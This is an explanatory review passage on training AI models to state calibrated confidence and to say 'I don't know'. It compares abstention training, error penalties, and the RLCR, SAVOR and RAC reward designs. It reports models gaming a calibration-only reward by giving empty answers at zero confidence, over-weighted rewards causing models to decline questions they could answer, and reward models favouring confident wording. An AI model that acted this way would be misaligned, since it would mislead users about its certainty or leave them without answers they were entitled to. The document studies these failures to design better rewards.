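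Two other tests are much weaker because they count only refusals, so a model that always refused would score 100%. On poor photographs taken by blind people, imitation raised the "truthful" rate from 84.3% to 95.6%. On medical images, CPO reached 93.9%, but the medical questions do have answers, and correct answers earn no credit.

Song and colleagues also measured the log-probability that the model assigned to the words "I don't know". With training, the average rose from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown questions and from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. They take this as proof that the model has internalised its boundary. But refusal became more probable on both kinds of question, and the gap between them grew only from 0.08 to 0.13. Averages this close don't show that the model can tell individual known and unknown questions apart.

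InBoL provides better evidence because its trained models refused more often on questions where the original model's repeated answers had been less accurate. This also held on A-OKVQA. The pattern could still reflect general difficulty, since questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. Training the same model on labels made for a different one would show how much of the pattern depends on the trained model's own knowledge.

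Learned refusal can also depend on the prompt. In a text experiment from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the test prompts left out that instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero. After imitation training, however, LLaVA refused most of the unknown Visual-Idk questions without a hint.

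*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained text models to abstain on questions about time and found that abstention learned through fine-tuning carried over only partly to other topics, while reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. A model trained on one set of images may also learn a cue that other images lack, such as the blanked-out table cells that He and Chen found in TUBench.

More varied examples may help. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) used a VLM's internal signals to train detectors for mistakes in reading text from images. On datasets the detectors had not seen, checking whether repeated answers agreed generally worked better. Only a detector trained on the most varied dataset beat this method, choosing correctly whether to abstain 67.5% of the time, compared with about 66%. A developer with only a narrow set of examples may therefore do better by comparing several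 sampled answers than by training a detector.

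## How can rewards favour humility over overconfidence?

A reward can favour humility by penalising a wrong answer more than "I don't know", or by rewarding a model for stating a confidence that matches how often it is right. The second approach has made small text models much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, and two methods from 2026 apply it to images. The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar subjects. The exact formula matters because some rewards teach a model to decline questions it could have answered.

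### Why guessing wins

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of naming a bird correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a passable reply with made-up facts.

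The same arithmetic applies in reinforcement learning when a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. It also helps explain the answers that Claude Opus 5.5 labelled as guesses in the room scans.

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

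p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t. Multiplying out the brackets gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the model's probability of being right is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

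### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty, and that the standard benchmarks should adopt such penalties instead of leaving them to specialised hallucination tests. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains scores better under one scoring system, and a model that usually guesses scores better under another. Stating the penalty means a single model can adjust how readily it answers and do well under both.

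Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading text models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple self-check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives accuracy under ordinary prompts and the average score when the prompt set the threshold at 50%, where each error loses one point.

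| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with self-check | Score with stated penalty | Score with stated penalty and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who compared versions by accuracy would reject the self-check, while one who penalised errors would keep it. Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the prompt mentions it. When the researchers applied the one-point penalty to answers given under ordinary prompts, the self-check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

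Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour, but not nearly enough. Without any self-check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the self-check, which is worse than declining every question.

In ordinary use, people rarely say how bad a mistake would be for them, and published guidelines don't specify this either. Kalai and colleagues cite the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits that ranking, so a developer who wants to train a model by this guideline still has to choose one. If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a model facing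 a penalty of 0.1 points should answer whenever it is more than 9% sure, while a model facing a penalty of nine points should wait until it is 90% sure.

### Rewards learned from people's preferences

Many requests have no answer key. Developers then show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a network called a reward model to predict the choice. A common formula is

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r_A − r_B)

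where r is the reward model's score for a reply and σ is the same function as in DPO. The language model then learns to write replies with high scores.

People who can't check an answer may prefer the one that sounds more confident, and the reward model will learn that preference. Suppose it scores "This is a stag beetle" at 1.2 and "This may be a stag beetle" at 0.7. The formula then predicts that people will choose the confident version 62% of the time. Reinforcement learning, however, consistently favours the higher-scoring version, so even this mild preference can make confident wording the norm.

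*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models by attaching a high or a low confidence score to the same reply. All of them were biased towards the high score, though to different degrees. A reward that favoured honesty would rate a bad reply higher when it came with low confidence. Language models trained with reward models also stated too much confidence on all five datasets. The study tested text models from 2024, so it doesn't show how strong the bias is in current reward models or in those that judge replies about images.

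*SAVOR*, a study of rewards for VLMs, provides some indirect evidence for images. Two kinds of preference training made InternVL3-8B better at identifying which objects a picture contains, but raised its calibration error (ECE) from 0.175 to 0.242 with one and 0.258 with the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a reward for calibration raised it more, to 0.272. A biased reward model can therefore contribute to overconfidence, but overconfidence can also arise without one.

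### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

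p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence, q, appears only in the last term, a penalty that is zero when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. Stating confidence honestly therefore gives the highest expected reward, which is p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose the instrument in the photograph of the distant musician has a 60% chance of being a violin and a 30% chance of being a viola.

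| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Violin | 60% | 0.36 |
| Violin | 100% | 0.20 |
| Viola | 30% | 0.09 |
| Something certainly wrong | 0% | 0 |

RLCR also discourages a model from giving every answer the same moderate confidence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. If it assigns 60% confidence to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its average reward is only 0.36. If its confidence matches its chance on each question, its average reward rises to (0.81 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.45. A reward based on calibration error alone would score both strategies equally.

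This formula is closely related to the penalty for errors. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the scores from many thresholds gives a reward of this type. If we draw t at random, with a weight of 2 × (1 − t) so that low thresholds come up more often, and count the answer only if the stated confidence is above t, the average score is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model to judge its confidence against every threshold, not just the single one set by a fixed penalty.

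RLCR trains a model to give a confidence score with its answer, but not to say "I don't know". Someone still has to choose the score below which to withhold the answer.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the text model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question requires information from two key paragraphs, but the researchers removed one or both from two thirds of the questions. The table shows results on other HotpotQA questions, with both key paragraphs present, and averages over six datasets unlike the training data.

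| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
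| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness almost always stated a confidence of 90% or more, which made the number useless. On HotpotQA, RLCR's calibration error was less than a tenth of that model's, and its accuracy was 0.9 points lower.

RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is still modest. For the model trained only for correctness, the average probability of the answer's tokens ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better, at 0.72. Its calibration error was 0.36, but recalibration could correct much of that. On familiar questions, then, RLCR's main benefit is a confidence score that users can use without recalibration. On the other datasets, RLCR also ranked answers better than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60.

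The RLCR model writes a short analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a confidence, but this analysis explains only part of the improvement. When the model trained for correctness was prompted to write a similar analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when prompted to skip the analysis. The improvement also varied with the starting model. On HotpotQA, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B.

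### When a wrong answer pays better

The scheme fails without the correctness term. If the reward is only minus the squared gap, an honest model's expected reward is −p × (1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can't guarantee a right answer, but it can always earn the maximum reward by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0%.

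Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took a model already trained to answer HotpotQA questions and continued training it with the squared gap alone. Its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect, because it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the reward only to the part of the reply about confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had mostly learned to report its average success rate.

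Giving too little weight to correctness can cause a partial version of the same collapse. If the squared gap counts twice, an honest model's expected reward is p − 2p × (1 − p), or p × (2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so giving up is better on hard questions. Tan and colleagues tested this and other rewards on small text models. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA questions from which they removed two sources at random. The log score in the fourth row adds ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which makes giving up worthwhile when p is below about 65%.

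| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, with the squared gap counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared gap only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the reward counted the gap twice, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Towards the end of training with rewards like this, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. It was failing to answer many questions that it could have answered, though a user might mistake this for humility.

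A developer could easily miss the problem because it appears on some datasets and not others. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the double weight hardly changed accuracy, but on DeepMath-103K it reduced accuracy to almost zero. Damani and colleagues also found that the log score did little harm on HotpotQA but reduced accuracy to zero on a simple guessing task. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model will find the loophole.

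A reward whose formula has no loophole still doesn't guarantee an accurate model. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe left the model with an accuracy of 33.1% on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% for the correctness reward. Its accuracy on the other datasets was close to normal, so the cause may be how training went rather than what the reward favours.

### Giving up before learning

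A direct reward for abstention has a different side effect: the model may never learn to answer hard questions that it would have mastered with practice. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. A model with a 20% chance of answering a hard question correctly scores higher on average by declining. But reinforcement learning improves a model by strengthening its successful attempts, and a model that always declines has none to strengthen.

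Damani and colleagues raise this concern, but their own experiment gives it little support. When prompted never to abstain, a model trained with these rewards scored 62.1% on HotpotQA, the same as RLCR. Its calibration error was 0.31, perhaps because the reward depends only on whether confidence is above 50%. They didn't report how well the model chose when to abstain, which is what these rewards are meant to teach.

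RLCR always gives some expected reward for attempting an answer, but very little when the chance of success is small. Raising that chance from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected correctness reward but only 0.0075 to the expected RLCR reward, so learning might be slower on the hardest questions. In a comparison by Tan and colleagues across four datasets, Qwen 2.5 3B was 0.7 to 2.1 points less accurate on hard questions when trained with the RLCR reward than with the correctness reward. This is consistent with slower learning, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

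### SAVOR: judging a question by the model's own attempts

SAVOR trains a VLM to state a confidence for its whole answer and for each visual detail it mentions. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same question, here eight. Each attempt is then compared with the others:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ spread of rewards in the group

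Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The reward is the sum of scores for correctness, calibration, abstention and the accuracy of the confidence in visual details, minus a small penalty for length.

The reward for abstaining also depends on the eight attempts. If fewer than 40% are correct, replying "I am not sure" earns 0.25 after weighting; otherwise it loses 0.15. The calibration part contains the same squared gap as RLCR, so an honest answer earns about p², where p is the fraction of correct attempts, ignoring smaller terms. With two of eight attempts correct, answering earns about 0.06 and abstaining earns 0.25. With six correct, answering earns about 0.56 and abstaining loses 0.15.

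This design needs questions with known answers, so it teaches a model about its own failures, not directly about missing evidence. It may also make abstention self-reinforcing. If abstentions count as incorrect attempts, a group with five abstentions and three right answers has an accuracy of 37.5%, so the model would earn a reward for declining a question that it got right every time it tried.

The table shows InternVL3-8B on the adversarial part of POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture.

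| Training | ECE | AUROC | Error rate after withholding the least confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.175 | 0.645 | 12.8% |
| GRPO without the calibration reward | 0.272 | 0.588 | 10.8% |
| SAVOR | 0.085 | 0.864 | 6.2% |

On HallusionBench, a test with visual illusions, the AUROC rose from 0.565 with ordinary GRPO to 0.845. This is the most impressive result, because relabelling the earlier confidences could not have produced it.

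SAVOR also gives the model a second look at the image when its confidence is below 50%. The system crops the region that the model attended to most and repeats the question, then abstains if confidence is still low. The second look was used on 14.2% of prompts and made the system 16.5% slower on average. It seems to improve the answers, since removing it lowered the POPE score from 92.4 to 90.5, slightly below the 90.9 of ordinary GRPO, and left calibration unchanged. The calibration reward seems to improve the confidence estimates, since removing it raised the ECE to 0.268 and lowered the POPE score only to 91.8.

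The calibration reward includes a bonus for each group of eight attempts if its calibration error is lower than the previous group's. All eight attempts get the same bonus, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average, and by the published formulas it can't affect training. Yet in an ablation, removing it reportedly raised the ECE from 0.085 to 0.139. Either the software doesn't match the formulas, or differences of this size can arise by chance, in which case the smaller ablation results mean little.

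Removing the abstention reward lowered the score on MMHal-Bench, where "unknown" is often the right reply, from 4.85 to 4.35 out of 6. SAVOR's confidence scores are clearly better, but the paper does not report how often the model abstains or how often it does so wrongly, so we do not know whether it says "I am not sure" when it should.

### RAC: less confidence when the picture gets worse

Ranking-aware calibration (RAC), by Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, never compares confidence with a target number. It makes two comparisons instead. Among eight attempts at a question, each right attempt should have a higher confidence than each wrong one:

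ranking loss = max(0, 0.05 − (confidence when right − confidence when wrong))

If a right attempt states 70% and a wrong one 68%, the loss is 0.03. At 80% and 60% it is zero.

The other comparison uses a clean picture and a copy damaged by noise, blur or a similar fault:

corruption loss = max(0, confidence on damaged − confidence on clean + m + α × s)

where s is the severity of the damage, and m and α set how far confidence should drop. The losses then lower the reward of the attempts involved.

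Cui and colleagues argue that a label of right or wrong is a poor target for confidence because it is not a probability. The derivation of RLCR answers this objection by showing that the squared gap is smallest on average when the model reports the true probability, even though each outcome is 0 or 1. Unlike the squared gap, a ranking loss is satisfied equally by a model that says 20% when right and 10% when wrong and by one that says 90% and 80%. The ranking loss also gives no correction if all eight attempts call the bag a "pouch", because there is no right attempt to compare them with.

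The table gives averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks and all levels of damage.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | GRPO | 43.8% | 0.359 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | With corruption loss | 52.0% | 0.358 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | With ranking loss | 55.7% | 0.336 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | With both | 54.4% | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 62.6% | 0.330 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With corruption loss | 62.0% | 0.305 |
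| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With ranking loss | 65.6% | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With both | 63.4% | 0.284 |

The ranking loss raised accuracy, but on the Qwen model it made calibration slightly worse, as one might expect from a loss that ignores the level of confidence. Using both losses gave the best calibration. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern in calibration, and its accuracy was also highest with both losses. Still, an ECE around 0.3 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 30 points on average, which is too much to rely on the model's stated confidence.

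The method is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the weight of the corruption loss from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 63.4% to 58.9%. At every level of damage, training only on heavily damaged pictures gave worse calibration than training on mildly damaged ones.

I would expect the corruption loss to matter most where damage hides the answer, but these benchmarks hardly test that.

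With ordinary GRPO, the 7B model answered 63.0% of questions correctly with clean pictures and 61.8% with severely damaged ones. Either the damage left the important details visible, as in a noisy photograph of a bus that is still clearly red, or the model could answer many of the questions without them. In both cases its confidence should barely have dropped, yet the loss trains it to be less confident on every damaged picture. Masking only the detail that a question asks about would better teach a model to recognise when evidence is missing.

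SAVOR's calibration error looks much lower than RAC's, but the figures come from different models and very different questions. Cui and colleagues did not compare RAC with a reward based on the squared gap, which would have been the most informative test.

### Confidence on new subjects

Learned calibration carries over only partly to unfamiliar datasets. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the six other datasets. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that 0.21 is high, though it was less than half the error of the model trained only for correctness. When they sampled several answers to the same question, the confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

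Testing on a single new dataset can also give a false impression of calibration. The model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. It stated 85% to 100% confidence, as it did everywhere else, and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

Training on a narrow subject can also make answers less accurate. In one version of RLCR, the model first learned to imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis and then trained on mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the imitation stage. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from filling in the answer field incorrectly rather than missing knowledge.

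There is less evidence on transfer for images. RAC's training data included parts of two of its six test benchmarks, and the published averages combine all six. SAVOR measured calibration on POPE and HallusionBench, which mainly test whether a model reports what is in the picture. It still fails on some questions that need knowledge from outside the image, such as the name of a rare beetle.
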